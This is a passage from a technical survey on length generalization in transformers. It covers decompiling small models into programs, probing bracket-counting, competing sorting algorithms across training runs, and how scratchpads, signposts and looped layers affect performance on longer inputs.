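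The researchers keep the shortest program that matches the model on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. An input counts as a match only if the program and the model agree at every step that had a label in training.

### The program for nested brackets

For brackets nested at most four deep, the model has to predict which symbols may come next. Its program has four lines. It averages all the tokens so far, compares the resulting shares, turns the comparison into a score for each possible next symbol, and allows the symbols with a positive score. The comparison follows three rules:

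- An opening bracket may follow if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of the start token.
- A closing bracket may follow if opening brackets have the larger share.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

The start token occurs exactly once, so its share is the unit in which the program measures depth.

| Read so far | Opening share | Closing share | Start token's share | What may follow |
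|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | Opening bracket or end |
| (() | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Opening or closing bracket |
| (((( | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | Closing bracket |
| (()) | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | Opening bracket or end |

The C-RASP program for brackets also has to count earlier errors. This one doesn't, because the model only ever reads strings from the language.

The rules are exact, but the step that compares the shares is still a small neural network, whose rules Huang, Bakalova and colleagues inferred from sample inputs. After 150 brackets, one unclosed bracket makes a difference of only 1/151, and the program's readable form doesn't guarantee that the network can detect it. The model got every string right up to length 100 and 98.3% right at lengths 101 to 150. That small decline would be consistent with the model implementing the right rule imprecisely.

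The program for depth 2 is less tidy because its attention head gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights, which later steps have to correct. If the correction were off by 0.5%, the computed depth of a balanced string of 200 symbols would be wrong by half a bracket. The program made no errors up to length 150, but the researchers note that the unequal weights may reduce accuracy on much longer strings.

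### The program for copying

When no symbol occurs twice, the copying program works as follows:

1. At every position, fetch the token one place back.
2. Find the position whose fetched token equals the current token.
3. Output the token at that position.

Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23. The lookup finds the position after 23 in the input, and the program outputs the token there, which is 6. Special cases for the separator and the end token start and stop the copying. This is the induction head that Huang and colleagues proposed for the task in 2024, but here an automatic procedure recovered it from trained weights.

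Every operation in this program comes from the library, so anyone can verify that the rule is right at every length. However, the program's attention is sharper than the model's because the library operations multiply their scores by 10,000, which gives the matching token practically all the weight however long the string is. Attention dispersion therefore can't affect the program, though it could still affect the model. With the library operations, the program copied 100% of strings correctly, up from 93% before they were substituted. The program shows which rule the weights approximate, but not how long a string the model can handle.

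### Which models yielded programs

The main results cover the best model for each task. A model counts as generalizing if it gets at least 90% of strings right at lengths 101 to 150.

| Tasks | Generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Regular languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. On parity and addition, even the best models scored only 93.9% and 50.0% at the training lengths, so they may have had no rule to extract.

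Comparing models for the same task is more informative. For five of the eight algorithmic tasks on which a model generalized, the researchers also had a model that was perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer strings. They could not extract a program from any of these five failing models.

Some of the successes are weak evidence. The programs for $1^*$, $(10)^*$ and $aa^*bb^*cc^*dd^*ee^*$ use no attention, because predicting which symbols may come next requires at most the current symbol. The program for $(aa)^*$ is better evidence because it fetches the position of the start token and checks whether the distance to the current position is even, as the theory had suggested.

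The researchers also trained ten models with different random initializations for each of the eight tasks. The models that generalized were usually the ones that could be decompiled into programs, but there were exceptions in both directions. On a task that interleaves three majority problems, none of the ten models generalized, but two yielded programs. On the task of copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten generalized, but only seven yielded programs.

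### Why fourteen languages and not thirteen

In 2024, transformers generalized on exactly the 13 languages that have C-RASP programs. The fourteenth language here contains the strings over 0, 1 and 2 whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. It has no C-RASP program, yet the best model got every test string right.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that their test strings were too easy because they lacked rare cases like those in the flip-flop study. A rough calculation supports this. If all three symbols are equally likely, a model that looks at only the last ten symbols gets more than 99.8% of strings of length 150 completely right, since ten 2s in a row rarely occur.

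But models failed the 2024 tests, which had no specially built hard strings either. The difference probably comes from how the models were chosen. The 2026 result is from the single model that generalized best across all the settings tried, while the 2024 result is an average of five runs.

One perfect score at length 150 does not contradict the theory. Decompilation also failed for the fourteenth language, which the researchers regard as support for the theory. That support is weak, because decompilation failed for four languages that do have C-RASP programs as well.

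### What a failed extraction can mean

All five failures among the generalizing models occurred when the method replaced layer normalization with a linear step. One of these models, which handles brackets nested at most three deep, is the same size as the depth-2 model, which did yield a program. The method probably failed on it because normalization does something in this network that a constant divisor can't reproduce. A heuristic that breaks on long strings is an unlikely explanation, because the model was perfect up to length 150.

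Normalization can be part of a correct method. In Chiang and Cholak's parity network, for example, it magnifies a signal that shrinks as strings grow. It also isn't the only obstacle to decompilation, since most of the models that had resisted decompilation still needed a large share of their connections when normalization was left intact.

Models that fail on long strings pose a different problem, because a program must match their outputs up to length 150, including their mistakes. An experiment tested the effect of this requirement on six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it. Programs had to match these models only at the training lengths. Under this looser requirement, three of the models could be simplified. The other three almost never matched their original outputs once normalization was made linear, even though nearly all the original outputs at these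 lengths were correct.

The first three fail later because normalization starts to matter in those models on longer strings, so a program fitted to short strings no longer gives the same answers as the model. Restricting the lengths doesn't explain these failures.

### What a 90% match can hide

A program that matches a network on 90% of random inputs may follow a different rule on the other 10%. For example, a network might count nesting depth only up to 20. By the formula for random balanced strings, about 96% of those with 150 symbols never nest deeper than 20, and the share is higher for shorter strings. A program that counts without a cap would match this network on over 99% of balanced strings if their lengths were spread evenly up to 150. The method could therefore extract an exact algorithm from a network that uses a heuristic.

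The threshold is also looser than it seems, because the final replacements can reduce the match. Two published programs passed at 92% and 94% after pruning, but their readable forms matched only 80% and 86% of inputs.

The match would be much stronger evidence if the program and the network also agreed on strings built to fall above and below a possible depth cap.

### Information that a network has and information that it uses

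A probe is a simpler way to look inside a network. It is usually a linear model trained to predict some quantity, such as nesting depth, from the network's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers remove the directions that the probe relies on and check whether the network's answers change. Two studies from 2026 did this with bracket languages and got seemingly opposite results.

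In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers on strings that mix several kinds of brackets, where each kind only has to balance separately. Removing one direction associated with depth from the network's 64-dimensional final vectors reduced whole-string accuracy to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

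Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used 20 or more kinds of brackets that had to nest correctly. Their probe's predictions correlated with nesting depth (0.67 on ordinary test strings), but removing the depth directions barely changed accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points on the harder versions of the task, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random token.

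The two tasks require different information. In Singh's task, a closing bracket is legal if its kind has a depth above zero. Sharma and colleagues scored whether the model chose the right kind of closing bracket for an opening one at least ten places back. The right choice depends on which bracket is still open, not on how many are. Their models might still use depth to decide whether a string can end, but this score would not detect that.

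The effect also depends on where the researchers remove the information. Sharma and colleagues found their probe directions in the output of the last layer, after attention. When they removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys instead, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. Directions that seemed irrelevant to the output therefore help the head attend to the matching bracket.

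Singh edited only the final vectors and did not rerun the transformer, so the experiment shows that the output step uses this direction but not how the network computes it. It also doesn't establish that the network counts, because predicting which brackets are legal requires only information about whether each depth is zero, and a capped counter would provide that too.

### Several explanations for one network

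Even a perfect match may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1 and is the same as parity for two-bit strings. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered.

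They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found many that did so perfectly, and a single circuit could be validly interpreted as several different combinations of logical operations. They then took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a candidate, they replaced the neurons' values with those from another input and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

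A program for a formal language has to match far more strings than the four possible inputs of XOR, which rules out more alternative explanations. The decompilation results were also fairly stable. Of 21 models, 10 gave the same program in every successful pruning run, and for 17, each run kept either a subset or a superset of the same connections. But a procedure can be stable because it always finds the same explanation out of several possible ones.

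This ambiguity matters for length generalization only if the competing explanations predict different answers on longer strings. Two programs that assign the same rule to different heads give the same answers at length 1,000. But a true bracket count and one capped at 75 give different answers on some strings of that length, even though they agree on every string of up to 150 symbols.

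## Models that agree on short inputs and differ on long ones

The true bracket count and the count capped at 75 are an invented example, but trained networks can differ in the same way. Networks with the same architecture and training data can reach the same perfect score and still give different answers on longer inputs. In a few cases, researchers have identified the internal difference responsible.

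### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small NoPE transformers to sort. Each input is 16 different whole numbers in random order, drawn from 1 to 256 in the main experiment. After a separator, the model writes them from smallest to largest, so 41, 7, 200, 8 should become 7, 8, 41, 200. The models have two layers, each with one attention head. One layer is enough in principle, because after writing 8 the model only has to find the smallest input number above 8.

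The models all had the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. They all reached 100% accuracy at length 16. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained model. Some models, which they call single-stage, still sorted perfectly. The accuracy of the others, which they call two-stage, dropped to about zero. Removing the first attention layer broke every model. With no layers removed, only the two-stage models stayed almost perfect on longer inputs.

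The numbers can't repeat, so the longest possible input has 256 of them. At that length the correct output is always 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a network that just added one each time would score 100%. Inputs of about 128 numbers are a better test, because adding one is right only about half the time. The two-stage models also did well at that length.

### Why longer inputs are harder to sort

The gap between a number and the next larger one in the input shrinks as inputs grow. If $K$ numbers come from the range 1 to $N$, the average gap is

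$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

and a simple count shows that a share $K/N$ of the gaps are exactly 1. The last column of the table gives approximate figures for numbers that are not near the top of the range.

| Numbers in the input | Average gap | Gaps of exactly 1 (%) | Input numbers among the next 16 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6 | 1 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25 | 4 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50 | 8 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100 | 16 |

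Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the failure of single-stage models to small gaps, which they say are rare in training and common in longer inputs. A single small gap can't be the cause, because about 63% of training inputs contain at least one pair of neighbouring numbers, and a model that got those wrong would not have reached 100% accuracy. Inputs with many close numbers, however, hardly ever occur at length 16.

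Consecutive integers are the extreme case. The chance that 16 random numbers from this range are consecutive is about 1 in $4 \times 10^{22}$, and training used about 246 million inputs. Single-stage models fail on even short inputs of this kind. When training and test inputs both had 32 numbers, single-stage models got 89% of the numbers in a consecutive run right, while two-stage models got all of them right. Single-stage models trained on inputs of 64 numbers, where close neighbours are common, made no errors on consecutive integers.

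An experimenter could therefore tell the two kinds of model apart using only short inputs. Length matters here mostly because longer inputs typically have different content, as with the deeply nested brackets in an earlier section.

### What the second attention layer adds

In a single-stage model, the head gives most of its weight to the next number but also some to other numbers slightly above the current one. The later feed-forward steps usually pick out the right one, even when a wrong number has the most weight. At the training length, about 3.6 tokens each get more than 4% of the head's weight. At eight times that length, 8.7 tokens do, so the feed-forward steps have to separate the right number from more candidates than in training.

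In two-stage models, the first layer's figure rises only from about 1.5 to 3.1. At average gaps, the second layer attends to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first layer.

The first attention layer seems to handle small gaps, and the second larger ones. With the second layer removed, most two-stage models still predicted the next number perfectly when the gap was 1, although they failed on ordinary inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues also forced each layer in turn to attend to a wrong number. Redirecting the second layer changed the prediction to that number almost every time, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first layer, while leaving what it passes to the second unchanged, often had the same effect at a gap of 1 but almost never at a gap of 20.

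The first layer also appears to give the second an upper limit for its search. In one test, the current number was 250, and the researchers chose which larger number the first layer attended to. The second layer then usually attended to a number between 250 and the chosen one. Its target rose as they raised the limit, but levelled off at around 300. A narrower search has fewer competing numbers to rule out, which should help on crowded inputs.

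These interventions are good evidence that the layers perform different functions. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that this division causes the length generalization, but that is less certain. In one set-up with two heads in each layer, every model was single-stage, yet all of them generalized. So did models with only one layer and two heads. Length generalization therefore doesn't always depend on a second layer. Perhaps two heads in the same layer can divide the computation in a similar way.

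The two-stage models are not exact algorithms either. Every model failed abruptly when a single gap between numbers was large enough, for example when most of the numbers lay at the two ends of the range. Training on longer inputs made this worse, because large gaps are rare in them. So a model can pass a test at every possible length and still make mistakes on unusual short inputs.

### Choosing the outcome through the initial weights

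When the numbers ranged from 1 to 128 and the initial weights in both layers had a standard deviation of 0.010, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. Raising the standard deviation to 0.013 in the second layer made all the models two-stage, while raising it to 0.012 in the first layer instead produced no two-stage models. Models steered this way mostly generalized as expected for their type, though too large a standard deviation in the second layer made some of them worse on long inputs.

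A plausible reason is that a layer with larger initial weights learns faster. If the first layer solves the task early, little error remains to train the second. Task size and model size also matter. With 64 possible numbers, nearly all models were single-stage, and with 512, most were two-stage. Wider token vectors had the opposite effect. With 256 possible numbers, every model that learned the task was two-stage when the vectors had 32 entries, and none was when they had 80.

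### The opposite result for finding the smallest number

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same architecture to output only the smallest of 16 numbers, this time drawn from 1 to 4,096 with repeats allowed. The models again differed in how much they depended on the second attention layer, but now the single-stage models generalized better.

The two kinds of model fail on different inputs. Two-stage models do badly when many numbers are close to the minimum. Single-stage models handle those inputs better but do worse with repeated numbers. Repeats draw attention away from the minimum, as extra tokens do in attention dispersion. To outweigh $n$ copies of the second-smallest number, the minimum's attention score must exceed theirs by more than $\log n$. The extra layer may help distinguish the minimum from these copies.

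Crowding and duplicates both become more common as inputs grow, but crowding increases much more. With 16 numbers, on average fewer than one other number lies within 100 of the minimum, and with 256 about six do. Even with 256 numbers, the chance that a particular number has a duplicate is only about 6%. This would explain why the model that handles crowding does better.

These results count against the idea that simpler solutions generalize better, if "simpler" means using fewer layers. The simpler solution generalized worse on sorting but better on finding the minimum. On a third task, paying an amount by always taking the largest coin that fits, models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better, but the correlation was weaker.

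The conjecture that transformers generalize on tasks with a short program concerns programs that are correct at every length. The single-stage sorter doesn't reliably carry out such a program, so these results don't refute the conjecture. The sorter uses fewer parts because it allows errors on inputs that almost never appear in training.

### Ten equal runs on addition

Larger models also show this split between runs. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers with 25 million weights to add numbers of up to 40 digits. The models wrote the last digit first, used markers to line up the digits, and combined randomized positions with FIRE, a position encoding in which the effect of distance on attention is learned. The best of ten runs got over 98% of 100-digit sums right.

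All ten runs saw the data in the same order, reached almost zero training loss and were perfect up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. It also varied when Zhou and colleagues kept the initial weights and changed only the order of the data, although some initial weights did well with almost any order. Accuracy on long sums rose and fell even within a single run, so the result depends partly on when training stops. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports similar swings for models that learned addition alongside related tasks with longer inputs.

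Larger models did not solve the problem. Results from a model with 268 million weights varied about as much between runs, and a model with 5 million did better on 100-digit sums. Stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, helped only a little.

The errors suggest that many of these models had learned roughly the right procedure. Excluding two runs with near-zero accuracy, more than 90% of the wrong 100-digit answers had just one wrong digit. A rule that stopped working at 40 digits would normally get many digits wrong, so occasional slips are the better explanation for these runs. The two failed runs may have learned something else, and their scores up to 40 digits would not have revealed it.

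### Two ways to track rearranged objects

Li and colleagues identified two state-tracking algorithms. Models that only combine neighbouring groups of rearrangements generally stay accurate on longer sequences than models that first work out whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

To identify the algorithm, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changes the final order. They then copied internal vectors from the original run into the altered one, at one layer and up to a chosen position, and checked whether this restored the original answer. In the parity models, copying over a range of layers and positions restored part of the answer but left its parity wrong. In the other models, copying restored parity and the rest of the answer together.

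Attention weights gave the same classification. Some early heads in the parity models attended mainly to rearrangements made of an odd number of swaps. In one model, a head favoured them at 90% of the lengths tested, compared with at most about 6% for any head in the models without the parity step.

Changing only the order of the training data could switch a model from one algorithm to the other. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models, another family of language models, usually learned pure grouping if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity version if they had not. Li and colleagues could also steer a model toward the parity version by first training it on parity alone, or toward pure grouping by first training it to predict the next symbol in artificial documents with recurring topics.

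The difference can appear late. In one of their experiments, they trained five GPT-2 models on progressively longer sequences. After training on sequences of 25 rearrangements, all five were perfect at that length, but only two already generalized to 50 when the researchers moved on to it. Those two turned out to use pure grouping, and the other three used the parity version.

### Bracket models with unrelated attention patterns

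Attention patterns distinguished the state-tracking models, but they are a poor guide to bracket models. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* examines two-layer transformers trained on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two kinds of bracket nested at most four deep. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. The second layer of a model that works like a stack would be expected to attend to the last unclosed bracket, but in most of these models it did not.

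The patterns also differed from run to run. The average squared difference between the patterns of two models was 2.20 with a positional encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Some models may still have shared an algorithm, because the later steps can extract the same information from many different weighted averages.

It was more useful to look at whether the whole computation cancels out completed pairs of brackets. If a string begins with ([ and continues with a thousand completed pairs, the next closing bracket must still be ], so those pairs should not affect the prediction. The paper proves, for a restricted class of two-layer transformers, that perfect prediction at every length requires the two brackets of each pair to cancel out in the second layer's sum. If each pair leaves a small remainder, the remainders add up and eventually outweigh the unclosed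 bracket.

At lengths of 400 to 500, models in this class with larger remainders were less accurate. The remainders shrank and accuracy improved when training included a penalty for changing the output after completed bracket pairs were added to the start of a string. When strings could end with brackets still open, remainder size no longer predicted accuracy, but the penalty still helped.

### How much one run can settle

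A successful run shows that an architecture can learn a task under a particular set-up, at least up to the lengths tested. It can also contradict a theory that predicts failure. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers to repeatedly look up an earlier occurrence of a symbol and move to the symbol after it. C-RASP has no attention that depends on matching content, so it predicts that this task should be hard, but the models generalized to longer inputs.

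A failed run shows much less. If 26% of runs find the solution that generalizes, as in the sorting experiment with equal initial spreads, a single run misses it about three times in four, and ten runs all miss it about 5% of the time. The 26% is also not a fixed property of the architecture, since a slight change in the initial weights changed the rate to 0% or 100%.

Failed runs can also make the required model size seem larger than it is. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, a group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably have concluded that three layers were too few. No one-layer model generalized, even when it was wide and perfect at the training lengths, which is much stronger evidence of a real limit.

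A theory may correctly predict failure but be wrong about the cause. Altabaa and colleagues found that their transformers could not fit even the training data for parity, which is further evidence that training is the obstacle there.

To say how transformers sort, researchers need enough training runs to estimate how often each method appears, and they have to report the spread of the initial weights along with the architecture. They should also classify the runs by an internal test, such as removing a layer, before looking at the results on long inputs. Otherwise they could easily define the kinds of model by the results they want to explain.

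## Pretrained language models and models that write out their steps

Most of what is known about how transformers generalize to longer strings comes from small models trained on one task. Researchers can train a small model a hundred times and count how often it learns each method, which isn't feasible with a large language model. The results might not carry over to large language models. Pretraining on huge amounts of text could teach general methods that small models never learn, and a language model can also write out intermediate steps instead of answering at once.

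### Parity in large models in 2022

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's pretrained LaMDA models on parity, using sizes from 244 million to 64 billion parameters. They trained the models on strings of up to about 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. Accuracy on the longer strings was poor at every model size.

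A second experiment kept all strings at 30 bits and varied the number of 1s. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 1s got all such strings right. Outside that range, they were almost always right at some counts and almost always wrong at others, so their average accuracy was about the same as guessing. Anil and colleagues explain that the models tended to give one fixed answer when 1s clearly outnumbered 0s and the opposite answer when 0s clearly outnumbered 1s. A table of sums with missing entries would fail in this way. Unfamiliar positions can't be the cause, because the length never changed.

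### Which limits survive pretraining

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compares pretrained models with the predictions of C-RASP on retrieval and copying. In the retrieval tasks, the model receives a string and then a query symbol, and must output a neighbour of that symbol. If the string is k 7 m 7 b and the query is 7, the symbol to the right of the first 7 is m and the one to the right of the last 7 is b. Finding the last occurrence is the flip-flop problem, so it has no C-RASP program. C-RASP predicts no difference between retrieving the left and right neighbours, or between copying forwards and backwards.

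The researchers first gave a few worked examples in the prompt to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on inputs of up to 100 tokens.

| Task | C-RASP program | Prompted models, up to 50 symbols | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101–200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, query occurs once | Yes | Fairly good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
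| Retrieval, first of several | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Retrieval, last of several | None | Poor | Drops |
| Copying without repeats | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copying with repeats | None | Nearly perfect forwards | Drops |

Contrary to the theory, the prompted models copy strings with repeated symbols well but have trouble finding a first occurrence, which should be easier. However, 50 symbols is a short test for copying. If the symbols were random letters and digits, a model could copy about 99% of such strings correctly by using only the last three symbols to look up the next one.

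The expected weakness appeared when the models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. Nearly all errors began at an ambiguous token, one followed by different tokens in different places in the paragraph. A lookup would go wrong at these tokens, but the finding is weaker evidence of a lookup if most tokens in such text are ambiguous. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly.

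The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Forward copying relies on induction heads, and backward copying relies on similar heads that fetch the symbol before the match instead of the one after it. Disabling the first kind ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying; disabling the second kind did the reverse. In the fine-tuned models, accuracy on the affected task fell to zero. Fine-tuning also strengthened the heads used for the task, which explains why the difference between directions largely disappeared.

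Pretraining thus changed which methods the model could readily use, but fine-tuned GPT-2 still failed where the theory predicts failure. That part of the result comes from one model, which is small by current standards.

### What must generalize when a model writes its steps

A transformer that answers parity directly has to do so in a fixed number of layers. If it writes the running parity after every bit, each step is trivial. For the string 0010100, it writes

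even, even, odd, odd, even, even, even

and the last word is the answer. Each new word depends only on the previous word and the current bit.

The model still has to find the current bit. To write the fifth word, it must read the fifth bit, which lies about one input length back, so the distance grows with the string. It can't search for the bit by content either, because the string contains only 0s and 1s.

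Anil and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write a running state also failed on longer strings. When the input was too long, errors appeared even in the first few steps, which a constant error rate per step would not produce. Adding padding so that the relevant bit was always equally far away helped but did not solve the problem. Models trained with every token hidden except the current bit and the last state generalized perfectly to longer strings. The update rule was therefore easy to learn, but the models had trouble finding its inputs.

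Other ways of marking the current position also help. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, a 2024 paper on the "inductive scratchpad", each step contains a pointer to the current bit, the bit itself and the parity so far. Models trained this way on up to 30 bits could handle longer strings, but near 55 bits success depended on the random seed. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained models on parity with written steps at lengths 10 to 40 and tested them at lengths up to 200. Replacing its position scheme, which links related tokens, with randomly shifted positions made length generalization much worse.

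Anil and colleagues had more success without fine-tuning. They described parity as a series of coin flips, each labeled with a number and a person's name, and showed a 128-billion-weight model a few short solutions. The model then wrote solutions of up to 20 steps with accuracy well above chance. The numbers and names probably helped, because the model could look up each flip by its label.

### A shorter record of the same string

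Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, removed the need to find the current bit. Their model writes "even" once and then a new state only when the parity changes. For 0010100, the whole record is

even, odd, even

A string with $k$ 1s always produces $k+1$ words. The model only has to alternate between the two words and stop after writing $k+1$ of them. This requires counting the 1s, counting the words written, and checking the previous word, so a C-RASP program can do the task.

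Small transformers trained on strings of up to 30 bits stayed accurate on strings of up to 60 bits with this format, but failed with a format that used a word for every bit. Kraus and colleagues show the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by accuracy on longer strings, so a typical run may do worse.

The short record is a different algorithm from step-by-step tracking, although it looks similar, and it does not depend on where the 1s are. The model also has to detect when two counts differ by one. In an averaging head that difference shrinks as the input grows, so an imprecise implementation could still fail at lengths well beyond 60.

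### Why more steps do not remove the limit

A transformer that writes out its steps can simulate any Turing machine if someone chooses its weights by hand. But Kraus and colleagues prove that if the steps must have a C-RASP program and the alphabet is fixed, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, however many steps it writes. TC⁰ is like AC⁰ but also allows majority gates, which check whether most of their inputs are 1.

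The proof adapts the argument about Alice and Bob that rules out copying arbitrary strings. Alice now has the whole input, and Bob writes the steps. He needs only the program's counts at the end of the input and at a few positions just before it. For parity, Alice only has to tell him the number of 1s. The number of possible messages is again polynomial in the input length, so a TC⁰ circuit can compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table with one entry for each message. Everything Bob writes follows from that short message, so writing more steps can't add information about the input.

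Parity is in TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Most researchers believe that tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps is not in TC⁰. If they are right, even an ideal learner that writes out its steps will fail on this task when the test inputs are long enough.

### Labels and logs

Letting the alphabet grow gets around the limit. Kraus and colleagues put a unique label, called a signpost, after every input symbol so that the model can find a position by matching labels. Random offsets in training ensure that the model also gets some training on labels needed only for longer inputs.

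Labels alone are not enough when a value changes several times, because the model would have to find the latest entry for that label. If each entry records both the old and the new value, the model can count changes instead. Suppose a memory cell starts at 0 and the log contains 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. There are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the cell now holds 1, regardless of the order of the entries. With labels and recorded changes, an idealized learner can generalize on any computation a Turing machine can carry out, using about four written tokens for each step of the machine.

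On the five-object task, small transformers trained on up to 30 swaps generalized to about 1.7 times that length with signposts, and further when change logs were added. Only one run generalized when training went up to 50 swaps. In a version with just two kinds of object, signposts mainly reduced errors in copying the right label or object, while change logs mainly reduced errors in updating the state. These separate effects fit the theory better than a general rise in accuracy would.

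Signposts can also remove part of the task. For true-or-false formulas, the labels in the input show which parts each "and", "or" and "not" applies to and the order in which to evaluate them, so the model no longer has to work out how the brackets nest. Its success is evidence that it can evaluate a labelled formula, but not that it can parse the original one.

### Checking a plan

A change log works because every entry records a real change. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, found the same distinction in planning. They trained small transformers to decide whether a list of actions is valid and reaches a goal. The training plans had 11 to 100 actions, and the test plans had 101 to 200.

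In one set of plans, actions add coloured balls to bags or remove them. If a colour can be added only when it is absent and removed only when it is present, the model can subtract removals from additions to tell whether it is in the bag. Accuracy stayed high on long plans in this version. If redundant additions and removals are allowed, this subtraction no longer works, and the model has to find the last relevant action, as in flip-flop. In this case, accuracy declined as plans got longer.

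The puzzle Lights Out is related to parity. Pressing a light on a five-by-five grid switches it and its neighbours on or off, so each light's final state depends on whether it was switched an odd or even number of times. The transformers performed at chance when each action named only the light pressed. They generalized perfectly when the action's name also specified which of the affected lights were on beforehand. This second encoding turns 25 possible presses into 512 actions and gives the model information it would otherwise have to track. Both encodings describe the same puzzle, so predicting length generalization requires knowing the encoding as well as the puzzle.

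### Transformers that reuse their layers

A looped transformer can take more steps without writing them out, because it applies the same layers repeatedly. Liang and colleagues trained such models to follow a chain of relations from one entity to another. In one design, the last position holds the current entity, and on each pass the model selects the next relation and updates the entity. In another, the model passes the result along the string from position to position. Both generalized past the training limit of 12 tokens but broke down on much longer inputs.

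For the first design, an intervention identified part of the fault. On inputs of length 30, the model got the next entity right only 5.5% of the time at steps 12 to 19. Replacing the vector that held the current entity with the one from a run on the first 20 tokens of the same input raised accuracy at those steps to 83.6%. The model could therefore still select and apply the right relation, but its representation of the current entity had degraded, which is good evidence of an imprecise implementation.

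Correct answers on long inputs do not always come from following every step. On one task, the model repeatedly multiplies a number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If it multiplies by 10 and then by 5, any starting number $s$ leads to

$$5(10s+1)+1 = 50s+6$$

which leaves a remainder of 6. Everything before those two inputs is irrelevant. Liang and colleagues found models that generalized on this task although most of the early intermediate results were hard to detect inside them.

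Repeated layers need not perform the same operation on each pass. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a looped model to walk eight steps along a graph. Its intermediate predictions advanced one step per pass on some inputs and two on others. With the weights fixed, changing only the vectors that entered the next pass could make the model take either one step or two.

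### Direct answers, written reasoning and code

A language model can answer a parity question directly, reason in writing first, or run a program. These methods test different mechanisms, so a score that mixes them is hard to interpret.

A direct answer tests what the model can compute in one pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that, in theory, one pass is not enough for parity on long random strings if numerical precision is fixed, so the model needs serial steps. One pass could be enough if precision grows with the logarithm of the length.

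*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes the zero-error horizon, the greatest length up to which a model gets every possible input right. A horizon of 20 on parity requires correct answers on all 2,097,150 strings of up to 20 bits. Testing every input prevents a lucky choice of samples from hiding errors, but it also means that a single slip can greatly lower the horizon. A model that followed the right rule but randomly got one string in 10,000 wrong would probably have a horizon of only about 11 or 12.

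When a model writes out its steps, the test measures whether it can find its place and carry a state forward. The length of the output is a further check on the model's method. The efficient algorithm in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps one bit of memory and reads each input bit once. A model that records a state for every bit should write about twice as much when the string is twice as long. If the output doesn't grow this way, the model must be using some other method.

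When a model writes code, the program does the counting instead of the network. A one-line program that counts 1s is an exact algorithm, so the test is whether the model writes the right program and gives it the right string. The length hardly matters if the program reads the string from a file, but if the model has to retype the string, it must copy a long sequence of repeated symbols, and one wrong bit changes the parity.

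*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) benchmarked language models and found that accuracy fell at each higher level of the hierarchy, with a sharp drop from context-free to context-sensitive languages. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average accuracy of 0.278. This differs from the uneven pattern in small transformers, perhaps because tasks at higher levels also require writing out more steps. Both o3 and GPT-5.2 are older than the strongest models of late 2026, so we can't tell from these results where current models fail.

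### When nobody knows the training lengths

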